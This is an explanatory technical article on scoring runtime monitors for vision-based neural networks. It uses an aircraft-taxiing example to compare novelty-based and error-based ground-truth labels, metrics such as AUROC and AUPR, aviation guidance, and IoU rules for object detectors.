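# How to Score a Perception Error Monitor: Ground-Truth Labels and Metrics

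## What a perception monitor does and how it is scored

A perception error monitor runs beside a neural network and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on the network's output. The network, or perception module, uses an image to estimate a physical quantity, such as a distance or an angle, and a controller acts on the estimate. Engineers add monitors because these networks tend to fail silently. Given an image quite unlike the training images, a network still outputs a number, with no sign that it is unreliable. To score a monitor, an evaluator runs it on test cases and counts how often its alarms occur on cases that warranted one. The harder step is deciding which cases warranted an alarm, and researchers have done this in at least four ways.

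### An aircraft that steers by camera

The running example is an aircraft that taxies along a runway by camera. Its best-known version, TaxiNet, came from Boeing. As *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes it, a camera on the right wing faces forward, and from each image the network estimates two quantities. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline. The *heading error* is the angle between the direction in which the aircraft points and the direction of the centreline. A short handwritten rule then does the steering. In the set-up of *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls at 5 metres per second down a simulated runway at Grant County International Airport, and the steering angle is

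φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

where p is the estimated cross-track error and θ the estimated heading error. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line. The rule has only the two estimates to go on. If the network puts the aircraft on the centreline when it is really 5 m to the right and pointing straight ahead, the steering angle comes out as zero and the aircraft stays 5 m to the right.

Studies set different limits on how far the aircraft may stray from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement was that it stay within 1.5 m. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, counted a failure only when the aircraft left the runway, which at Grant County meant 10 m from the line. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, set the limit at 6 m in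 their version of the task. Their simulations also show why such a system needs a monitor. They trained a network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates became inaccurate as soon as the rain began, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

Taxiing remains a standard test case, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it as one of its two benchmarks. In July 2025, a real Cessna of the same type, with autonomy technology from Joby Aviation, taxied itself at a base in Hawaii, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (2025).

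### From score to alarm

An onboard monitor does not have the aircraft's true position, so it has to judge the camera-based estimate from indirect signs. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) group these signs by source: the image itself, the values inside the network's hidden layers, the network's output, or a different sensor. The monitor uses one or more of these to compute a single number for each image, called the monitor score. A high score means that the estimate looks doubtful.

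Perception monitors commonly use four kinds of score. Softmax confidence is the highest probability that a classifier's last layer gives to any class, and a low value suggests the classification may be wrong. Distance in feature space measures how far the hidden-layer values for a new image are from those for the training images. Autoencoder reconstruction error measures how poorly a second network rebuilds an image. That network learns to compress and rebuild the training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the estimates of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

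None of these measures error directly. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for object detectors, notes that detectors often give wrong answers with high confidence, and that a missed object may produce no output to assign a confidence to. The taxiing network outputs two numbers rather than classes, so it has no softmax confidence. Sinha and colleagues used an autoencoder. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal tried an ensemble of five TaxiNets and found regions of the runway where all five agreed on a wrong estimate. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues adapted an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs from a landing network.

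The monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad estimates but also interrupts more good ones. How much an interruption matters depends on the fallback, the safe action that follows the alarm. In the system of Sinha and colleagues, the aircraft brakes to a stop and does not resume, so one false alarm ends the run. In the system of Gupta and colleagues, each flagged image reduces the speed by 0.01 m/s, and normal steering returns with the first image that passes. At that system's rate of 25 images per second, an unbroken string of alarms would take 20 seconds to stop an aircraft moving at 5 m/s. An isolated false alarm therefore barely slows the aircraft, but a true alarm that is raised late may not stop it in time. The aims of the taxiing demonstration in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020)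 include keeping the aircraft on the runway and minimising unnecessary stops.

### Counting alarms against labels

In this invented example, an evaluator has labeled 1,000 runway images. Fifty are positives, meaning images the monitor should flag, and 950 are negatives. At a certain threshold, the monitor raises 78 alarms, which break down as follows.

| | Positive (alarm wanted) | Negative (no alarm wanted) |
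|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 40 true positives | 38 false positives |
| **No alarm** | 10 false negatives | 912 true negatives |

We can calculate three ratios from this table. The *detection rate*, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the monitor flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of negatives that it flags (38 out of 950, or 4%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct (40 out of 78, or 51%). Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common positives are in the test data. With ten times as many negatives, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 380 false alarms, and its precision would fall below 10%.

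Moving the threshold changes all three.

| Threshold | Positives flagged (of 50) | Negatives flagged (of 950) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 190 | 96% | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 40 | 38 | 80% | 4% | 51% |
| High | 20 | 2 | 40% | 0.2% | 91% |

The *ROC curve* (for receiver operating characteristic) plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Each row of the table is one point on it. The area under the curve, *AUROC*, summarizes the curve in one number. Joining the three points here to each other and to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.95. This means that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative about 95% of the time. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC doesn't require the evaluator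 to choose a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds at which no aircraft could usefully operate.

Real monitors can perform much worse than the invented one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The network made a mistake on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor compared values from near the network's output with those it had recorded for correct detections. The shares reported in the paper imply that this monitor had a detection rate of about 20%, a false-alarm rate of 8% and a precision of 38%.

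### What counts as a positive

Every figure in the invented example depends on the split into 50 positives and 950 negatives. Neither the images nor the monitor determines that split, so someone has to define a positive before the table can be filled in. Ferreira and colleagues point out that switching definitions only requires toggling the labels. The images and scores stay the same, but the counts move between columns, which changes the detection rate, precision and AUROC.

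Four definitions are in use:

- **Novel input:** the image is unlike the training data.
- **Wrong output:** the estimate differs from the correct answer, which for a distance means by more than some tolerance.
- **Contract violation:** the error lies outside the set that a safety proof allows for the aircraft's true state.
- **Closed-loop failure:** the aircraft, steering on the network's estimates from this point on, leaves the runway.

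Labelling by novelty doesn't require knowing the correct answer, while labelling by closed-loop failure comes closest to the accident the monitor is meant to prevent. An estimated distance is never exactly right, so the middle two definitions also need a threshold for how much error is acceptable. Sinha and colleagues describe this problem as "how bad is too bad".

Suppose an image is taken on a clear morning, with the aircraft 5 m to the right of the centreline, the runway edge at 10 m, and a painted marking just coming into view. The network reports 3.8 m, an error of 1.2 m. The image is not novel, because the light, weather and runway are all familiar from the training data. The output is wrong if the evaluator tolerates errors of up to half a metre. It does not violate the contract if the proof allows errors of up to 1.3 m, the bound that Sinha and colleagues designed their controller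 around. The image is a closed-loop failure if, as the aircraft rolls on, the marking fills more of the view, the network responds to it as though it were the centreline, and the aircraft follows it off the runway.

The last two verdicts are consistent because the proof guarantees safety only while every estimate stays within the bound, and the estimate from a later image exceeded it. If it were raining but all the estimates were the same, the earlier image would become novel and the other three verdicts would not change.

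The image is made up, but Gupta and colleagues found its elements in simulation. Runway markings caused TaxiNet to guide the aircraft away from the centreline until it left the runway. Some starting positions had a small error but eventually led to failure, while others had a large error but led to a safe run.

An evaluator can apply the last three definitions only because a simulator or a survey instrument supplies the true position. That position isn't available in flight, so the monitor has to estimate the label without it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) explain in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that perception contracts cannot serve directly as monitors for the same reason, since they state the allowed outputs for each true state.

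### Hendrycks and Gimpel's two tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) separated two of these definitions in an early and influential paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They worked mainly with classifiers. In error and success prediction, the task is to predict whether the classifier will get a test example right. In in- and out-of-distribution detection, the task is to determine whether the example comes from a different source than the training data. They used the same score, the highest softmax probability, and the same pair of metrics for both tasks.

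Hendrycks and Gimpel set accuracy aside because, when positives are rare, a monitor can score well by never raising an alarm. In the invented example above, such a monitor would be right on 95% of the images. They used AUROC first, then added AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positives are. Random guessing gets an AUPR about equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR means little without that share, which they reported alongside it. They also warned that if a classifier is always wrong, its monitor gets a perfect AUPR for error detection.

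Their results show how much a monitor's score depends on whether the label marks errors or novel inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the softmax score separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 97%. The same kind of score reached 85% when the novel inputs were letters from printed typefaces. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC was lower for errors (87%) than for novel scenes (91%). The two metrics could also give quite different impressions of the same monitor. For MNIST errors, the AUROC was 97% but the AUPR was 48%, which is far above the 1.7% expected from guessing but still far from reliable.

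They did not score error prediction for a speech recognition system that transcribes whole sequences of speech sounds, because its errors "are not binary" but range from slight to severe. Cross-track error also varies by degree, so the runway example needs a tolerance to define which outputs count as wrong.

Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to the recordings for a second speech network, which classified short slices of sound. The noise had little effect on the network's error rate, which was 29.7% on the full clean test set and 30.4% on the noisy recordings. The softmax score averaged an AUROC of 80% at detecting the noisy recordings and a set of Chinese speech, while an extra component trained to recognise abnormal inputs averaged 97%. That is a large improvement under the novelty label, but under the error label most alarms on the noisy recordings would have been false, because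 the network classified those slices correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel still counted the result as a success, arguing that it may matter in practice to know that an input is unfamiliar even when it does not much confuse the network.

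## The case for counting novel inputs as positives

An error rate measured on test images applies only to images like them. If 1% of the taxiing network's estimates are wrong on clear-morning test images, engineers can expect about 1% on the next clear morning, but they have no grounds for expecting any particular rate in rain. On this view, an unfamiliar image warrants an alarm even if the network's estimate happens to be right, because nobody has evidence about how the network will handle it.

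*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about landing. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, and according to its main software standard, DO-178C, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Engineers can also check ordinary code against a specification, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so it has no such specification. Test results alone may not show whether the network has learned something general or is relying on a coincidence in the data, such as a shadow that always falls on the same side in the morning.

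The argument can be written as a bound. Let *e* be the network's error rate on familiar images, *n* the share of novel images in operation, and *d* the share of novel images that the monitor flags. Since nothing is known about the error on novel images, assume the worst, that every unflagged one produces a wrong output. The share of all images that produce a wrong output and no alarm is then at most

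(1 − n) e + n (1 − d)

If 5% of images are novel and the network's error rate on the rest is 1%, the bound is 5.95% without a monitor and 1.45% with a monitor that flags 90% of the novel images. The formula uses the detection rate under the novelty label directly, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the network performs in rain. However, the detection rate measured in testing has to hold for the novel inputs the aircraft will meet in operation.

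Novelty labels are also easy to produce, because the evaluator doesn't need the aircraft's true position. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out that novelty labels depend on the task and the training data, whereas errors differ from network to network. A team that retrains on the same images can therefore keep its novelty labels. If it adds rainy images to the training set, rain stops being novel and the labels have to change.

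A further argument is that a classifier has no correct answer available for an input outside its classes. A network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about a frog. Guérin and colleagues accept this, although they oppose the novelty label. The closest equivalent for the taxiing network is an image with no runway in it, for which no distance from the centreline would be correct. The argument does not apply to rain, because the aircraft still has a true position and the network may estimate it well.

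### What EASA asks for

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) set out its expectations for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper's use cases include an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. It is early guidance to give applicants a view of future requirements.

Much of it rests on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a component is designed to work. Engineers describe the domain with a list of parameters, each with a range and a distribution. For taxiing, these might include rainfall and the height of the sun. EASA wants applicants to build systems that can monitor three things:

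- whether the inputs stay within the design domain, in both range and distribution
- whether the outputs stay within specified performance boundaries
- whether the confidence in the outputs stays at a specified level

The argument above is the case for monitoring inputs, since EASA treats the design domain as the region where performance "is guaranteed". EASA also defines generalisation narrowly, as good performance on unseen data from the training distribution. When an input falls outside the domain, something other than the network has to ensure safe operation. EASA notes that checking whether an input is inside the domain can be fairly simple for a few numbers but much harder for an image. For images, it suggests that applicants could consider an out-of-distribution discriminator, a component that checks whether an image resembles the training data.

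EASA uses "novelty" more narrowly than most machine-learning researchers. An *outlier* is outside the range of at least one parameter listed in the design domain. A *novelty* is inside every listed range, but engineers would have excluded it if they had listed one more parameter. For example, if the design domain for taxiing specifies light, rain and runway but not the state of the camera lens, an image taken through a muddy lens on a clear morning is a novelty. Checking the listed parameters would not catch it, which is a good reason to compare images directly with the training data.

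The guidance supports monitoring for novel inputs, but it does not make novelty the only label. Two of the three monitoring objectives concern outputs, and none specifies how to score a monitor. EASA is still developing formal rules, and in November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

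### How evaluators build novelty test sets

To measure a detection rate, an evaluator needs images labeled as familiar or novel. By convention, the familiar ones come from the test portion of the dataset used for training. Guérin and colleagues describe several ways to obtain the novel ones.

The easiest way to get novel inputs is to borrow another dataset. For example, evaluators who have trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, can use photographs of house numbers as the novel set. The two datasets share no classes, so the network cannot classify any of the borrowed images correctly. The borrowed images may also differ from the familiar ones in many other ways, which can make them easy to detect. Holding out a class usually gives a harder test. The evaluator might remove all the dogs, train the network and the monitor on the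 remaining classes, and then use the dogs as the novel set.

Evaluators can also keep the subject and change the image by adding noise, blurring the picture, altering the brightness or simulating rain. In one driving study that Guérin and colleagues cite, the network trained on sunny images, and rainy and snowy images from YouTube served as the novel set. The rain that Sinha and colleagues simulated on the runway belongs in this group because a correct estimate still exists.

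Adversarial changes are small alterations, often too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network fail. They weaken the claim that novelty labels are independent of the network, because the attacker usually computes the changes for a particular network.

Guérin and colleagues used most of these methods in their experiments. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine novel sets: three from other datasets, three made by changing images in different ways, and three made with different adversarial attacks.

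### Where novelty begins

Inputs from a borrowed or held-out class are fairly clearly novel, but it is unclear how much an image must change to count as novel. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and running a standard image classifier on them.

| Brightness factor | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
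| 4 | 37.9% |

Accuracy falls at every step, and no step stands out as the place where novelty begins. At factor 2, the network classifies about 80% of the images correctly. Labeling them all novel counts those correct predictions as positives, while labeling them all familiar counts the other 20%, which are errors, as negatives. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image at factor 2 would have a perfect detection rate on them if they are labeled novel, but all of its alarms would be false if they are labeled familiar. Even at factor 4, the classifier is right almost four times as often as a random guess among ten classes. Guérin and colleagues had to pick a setting for their experiments, and they used factor 3.

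They also looked for a principled boundary between familiar and novel images. One option is to call an image familiar if it lies in the convex hull of the training images, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. They cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that new images almost never meet this condition, so even the ordinary test images would be novel. Another option is to ask people. For one benchmark, two annotators judged each image, but an image that people find difficult is not necessarily difficult for a network.

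A third option is to call a set of images novel when the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. At a level of 75%, brightness factor 2 would be familiar and factor 3 novel. This rule is unambiguous once someone has chosen the level. However, it requires knowing the correct answers, and its labels change with the network, so it loses the two practical advantages of novelty labels. It also applies only to sets of images, while a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

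A defender can reply that engineering limits are often set by convention. Under EASA's approach, an applicant could declare a maximum rainfall, and the evaluator would label every image taken in heavier rain as a positive. The limit would still be a choice, but the applicant would have to declare it in advance and others could check it. But Dario and colleagues argue that boundaries set for the whole system do not always match those that matter in the image data. A few drops on the lens in light rain might change an image more than heavy rain would with a clean lens.

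### Detectors built on classifiers

Even if everyone agrees on the boundary, a monitor still has to detect inputs outside it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most popular methods are poorly suited to this. These methods compute their scores from a classifier that has only learned to tell the familiar classes apart. Distance in feature space and softmax confidence therefore measure only how the classifier responds to an image. An image from an entirely different source can still produce ordinary hidden-layer values and a confident answer.

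In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the novel class, their hidden-layer values almost completely overlapped with those for cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish the two. A standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, and fitted a simple linear classifier to separate familiar from novel images using the hidden-layer values of both. A real monitor would not have the novel images in advance, so this estimates the best that any score based on those values could do. On a difficult set of novel images, the classifier still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, even with the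 largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. They also found that the features best suited to detecting one novel set could make the score worse on others. The bound requires a detection rate measured on one kind of novelty to carry over to another, and these results suggest that it may not.

Confidence scores had a different weakness. Many familiar ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to give. Confidence scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, more than 60% of the novel images also passed, so the detection rate was below 40%. At a detection rate of 40%, the bound in the earlier example would be almost 4%.

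They tested several remedies:

- **Uncertainty about the network's own weights**, which ensembles approximate, shrinks as the training set grows. The novel inputs remain just as novel.
- **Training the network to be unsure about sample outliers** improved detection on most of the benchmarks with unknown classes. It also cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "anything else" class** worked only for novel inputs similar to the examples used in training. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as novel but struggled with hamsters.

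A model that learns the distribution of familiar images without any class labels might seem to avoid the problem. Li and colleagues give a small counterexample in which familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A monitor that models the familiar data perfectly treats points far from 0 as suspicious in either direction. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, treats higher values as more suspicious and reaches about 0.92, the best possible result here. The ideal score is the ratio

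p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

and even a perfect model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator.

Most of this evidence counts against the detectors, not the label. Li and colleagues score every method by whether it finds novel inputs, and call for better ways to find them. They say that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks, but that training a network only on vehicles doesn't require it to learn the difference. Their argument about classifiers does not apply directly to the autoencoder that Sinha and colleagues used for taxiing, because it learns from the images alone.

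However, the ratio raises a problem for the novelty label, because its numerator depends on which novel inputs the evaluator has in mind, so a monitor has no single AUROC for novelty in general. Li and colleagues also doubt that mild changes should trigger alarms. They would often prefer a network that copes with noisy images, or with images from a different hospital, to a monitor that flags them. Suppose a network that guides a taxiing aircraft has learned to ignore rain so well that its later layers carry almost no trace of it. A monitor that reads those layers would miss the rain and score badly under the novelty label, even though the aircraft stayed on the centreline.

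### A trained class in the novel set

Labeling an input as novel does not require knowing its correct answer, but it does require an accurate record of the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark labeled memos as novel, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector had learned what was familiar partly from them. The benchmark therefore counted it as failure when the detector correctly treated memos as familiar.

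Balachandran first replaced the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, without changing the network or detector. The AUROC rose to 0.936. He then removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, so that memos were novel too, and the AUROC was 0.911. In all, he retrained 35 models, 20 on documents and 15 on newsgroup posts, and the below-chance results disappeared.

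He also proposes a test for this kind of leak, which compares ordinary detectors with a simple classifier that has access to the labels. If the classifier separates the "novel" class almost perfectly while every ordinary detector does poorly, the class may have been in the training data. The test flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated cases and only 1 of 32 clean ones. It also flagged 1 of 24 standard benchmark pairs, but Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of that pair of datasets, not to a leak. Leaks therefore seem to be a risk mainly when evaluators hold out classes, and less so when they borrow a separate dataset.

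Borrowed datasets can have the reverse fault. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half of the images in some widely used novel sets contained objects from familiar classes. Evaluators can correct both faults by checking the data, so neither is a reason to abandon the label. The check is much harder for a network pre-trained on internet-scale data, because few evaluators could say with confidence what that data leaves out.

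### Novelty as one label among several

Dario and colleagues defend novelty monitoring by giving it a smaller role. They propose separate monitors for conditions outside the design domain, unfamiliar images within it, and abnormal behaviour by the network. They class a novel input as a *data threat*, which could cause a failure but may not. A correct estimate in rain therefore doesn't count against the novelty monitor, which is meant to detect the threat. But each alarm on an image that the network handles well may stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

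Valentin and colleagues propose a way to reduce such alarms. They split the internal features of a landing network into *content*, such as runway edges and markings, and *style*, such as haze and colour. Their monitor checks whether the network has found enough of the features needed for the task. In principle, even an unusually hazy image would pass if the runway were clearly visible. On an artificial dataset made from landing images, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the network's 512 features, most of them content. They call the inputs the monitor should reject "out-of-model-scope", a term that Guérin and colleagues use for inputs that lead to wrong outputs.

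None of these refinements addresses the network's errors on familiar images. In the bound, those errors make up the term (1 − n) e, which does not depend on the novelty detection rate. In the earlier example, a monitor that caught every novel image would still leave a bound of 0.95%. The errors that runway markings caused in TaxiNet are of this kind if its training images included similar markings, and Guérin and colleagues confirmed in simulation that even a perfect novelty detector misses some errors. They still recommend keeping novel images in the test data to help provoke errors, and labelling each image by whether the network gets it right.

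## The case for counting wrong outputs as positives

A taxiing aircraft that acts on a wrong estimate steers wrongly even if the image was familiar, and a correct estimate does no harm even if the image was novel. This is the basic reason for labelling test images by whether the network got them right, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in their error-prediction task. Guérin and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. Let *f* be the network and Ω an oracle, an imaginary function that returns the correct answer for any input. The *model scope* of *f* is the set of inputs on which the two agree, within a tolerance if the answer is a distance:

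D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The ideal monitor raises an alarm on every input outside this set and on no others. Guérin and colleagues call the inputs outside the set *out-of-model-scope*.

Nobody can map the whole scope because, as Dario and colleagues point out, that would take the correct answer and the network's output for every possible image. But an evaluator needs only a sample of images with known answers, and can run the network on them and compare its outputs with those answers. Because errors differ from network to network, each network has its own scope and its own ideal monitor.

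### Novelty as a stand-in for error

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers used novelty detection as a stand-in for error detection because they believed a network has learned what its training data contain. A stand-in is useful when the real target is hard to measure, but errors are easy to measure here because the usual benchmarks include the correct answers.

Novelty is an imperfect stand-in for error. When the network handles a novel input correctly, a perfect novelty monitor still raises an alarm, and the system loses a usable estimate. When the network gets a familiar input wrong, the same monitor lets the estimate through to the controller, which is the more dangerous mistake. If the novel inputs belong to classes the network has never learned, it cannot get them right, so only the second problem remains.

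Those errors can be numerous. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), the networks classified 73% of the familiar CIFAR-100 test images correctly. The novelty label counts the other 27% as negatives, so a monitor is penalized for flagging them. Even training images can lie outside the scope. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They recommend leaving such images out when fitting a monitor, because the network's hidden-layer values for them probably differ from those for the rest of their class.

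The error label also weakens Li and colleagues' objection that confidence scores don't measure novelty. If the aim is to catch wrong answers, it makes sense to measure the classifier's uncertainty.

This argument is limited because evaluators can measure error only on images they have and whose correct answers they know. If the test set contains no snow, the error label provides no evidence about snow, and the case for treating snow as suspect still stands. Dang and colleagues, like Guérin and colleagues, therefore adopt the error label but keep novel and altered images in their test data. Evaluators still have to choose which unfamiliar conditions to include, but they no longer have to decide how far a picture must be brightened before it counts as novel.

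### Stated purpose and actual test

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reaches much the same conclusion by comparing papers' stated goals with their evaluations. Papers on novelty detection commonly begin with the danger that a classifier will fail without warning, but then test their methods against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on whether the classifier failed. Jaeger and colleagues accept that label for tasks with no classifier, such as finding anomalies in unlabeled data. However, most of this research involves a classifier, and its stated purpose is to catch that classifier's mistakes.

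Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. People may disagree about whether an ape of a breed missing from the training data is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape". Given a meerkat or a house number, the classifier is wrong whatever it answers. It is also wrong if it mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, yet scoring against outlier labels rewards a monitor for accepting that answer. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) makes the same criticism, and reports that the ranking of two scores reversed when only correctly classified images counted as familiar.

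*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that evaluations still mostly handle familiar and novel data separately, and calls for testing the whole system on both together.

Jaeger and colleagues make one exception to the error label, for tests of how well a monitor detects new classes in particular. Such a test might combine 10,000 familiar CIFAR-100 images, of which the network gets 73% right, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from classes it was not trained on.

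| Labelling rule | Familiar, correct (7,300) | Familiar, wrong (2,700) | New class (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel input | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Wrong output | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Proposed rule for new-class tests | Negative | Left out | Positive |

The novelty label rewards the monitor for missing the 2,700 familiar errors. The error label corrects this, but then about a fifth of the positives are unrelated to new classes, and the detection rate mixes the ability to catch familiar errors with the ability to catch errors on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore drop the familiar errors from this test. This is reasonable for a narrow question, but a monitor could do very well and still miss every familiar error, so the evaluator needs a separate test for those.

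### Monitors that change their own labels

Some monitors only read values from a finished network, while others require changes to how the network is trained, such as an extra objective or *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network. These changes affect which answers the network gets wrong, and therefore the labels used to score the monitor. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method can look better because it has made the network worse.

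To see how, suppose the 50 positives in the invented runway test from earlier were wrong outputs, of which the monitor flagged 40. A second team adds a training objective for its monitor, and its network makes the same 50 errors plus 100 new ones that are easy to spot. The second monitor flags 40 of the original errors and all the new ones, so its detection rate is 93% (140 of 150), against 80% for the first. But it still misses 10 wrong estimates, and the aircraft has 100 fewer correct ones.

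Reporting the network's accuracy next to the monitor's score would expose this problem, but readers would then have to weigh the two numbers against each other. Jaeger and colleagues prefer a single metric that scores the network and its monitor together. The novelty label avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the network.

### What counts as wrong in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. Evaluators usually judge a box by its *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area the two cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the detector draws the same box 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

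Whether that box is wrong depends on the threshold. Dario and colleagues report that most applications use 0.5, which the box passes. They chose 0.7 for detecting runways because safety-critical uses may need more accurate positions, and the box fails that threshold. Valentin and colleagues note that a distant runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and that errors above two pixels in locating its corners may put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. Shifting a ten-pixel-wide box sideways by two pixels also gives an IoU of 0.67, which passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

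*On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested detectors on unusual street scenes and instead lowered the overlap threshold to 0.1 for one dataset. The detectors often found the objects, but the overlap did not reliably exceed 0.5.

The evaluator then needs a rule for turning box errors into one label for the whole image. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if the detector misses a runway or draws a spurious box. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, a study of monitors for driving, count any missed object but ignore spurious boxes. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) is more lenient, and counts an image as wrong only if the detector's precision or recall on it falls below 0.75. For a street scene with ten vehicles, the rules give these verdicts:

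| Detector's output | Any missed or spurious box | Any missed object | Precision or recall below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 9, adds none | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Finds 10, adds 2 spurious boxes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Finds 7, adds none | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Keser and Knoll chose their rule because earlier monitors for driving learned to predict an average accuracy for each image, and an average over classes can stay high even when the detector misses an object. *TRIM* also looks for signs of missed objects, both those the detector is missing now and those it will miss in the near future.

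The labels also depend on the detector's confidence threshold and on the people who annotated the images. A detector reports only boxes whose confidence exceeds the threshold, which Dario and colleagues set at 0.695. Lowering it would usually produce fewer missed objects and more spurious boxes, so some images would change label even though the network's weights stayed the same. Keser and Knoll show apparent false alarms on images where the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had left out. The extra boxes don't affect the label under their rule, but under the stricter rule of Dario and colleagues, these correct detections would count as spurious and make the image a positive.

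### Unequal errors, lucky answers and repeated labelling

One objection to the error label is that it gives every error the same weight. With a tolerance of half a metre, cross-track errors of 0.6 m and 6 m each count as one positive. A monitor that catches many small errors but misses a large one can therefore score higher than a monitor that catches the large error but misses the small ones.

The box rules have the same weakness. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, shows two detections with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4. Both count as false positives at a threshold of 0.5, but braking would have been right if the pedestrians had been on a collision course. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) holds that anyone who uses IoU must argue how it relates to safety. It offers another rule, that a pedestrian detection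 is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the true one. Under this rule, a box that surrounds the true one and is twice as wide and twice as tall would be safe with an IoU of 0.25, while a box that cut off 5% of the pedestrian would be unsafe with an IoU of 0.95.

This is a serious objection to carelessly chosen tolerances, but it doesn't support the novelty label, which ignores the size of the error. The obvious remedy is to derive the tolerance from how much error the controller can withstand, which is already close to using a safety contract.

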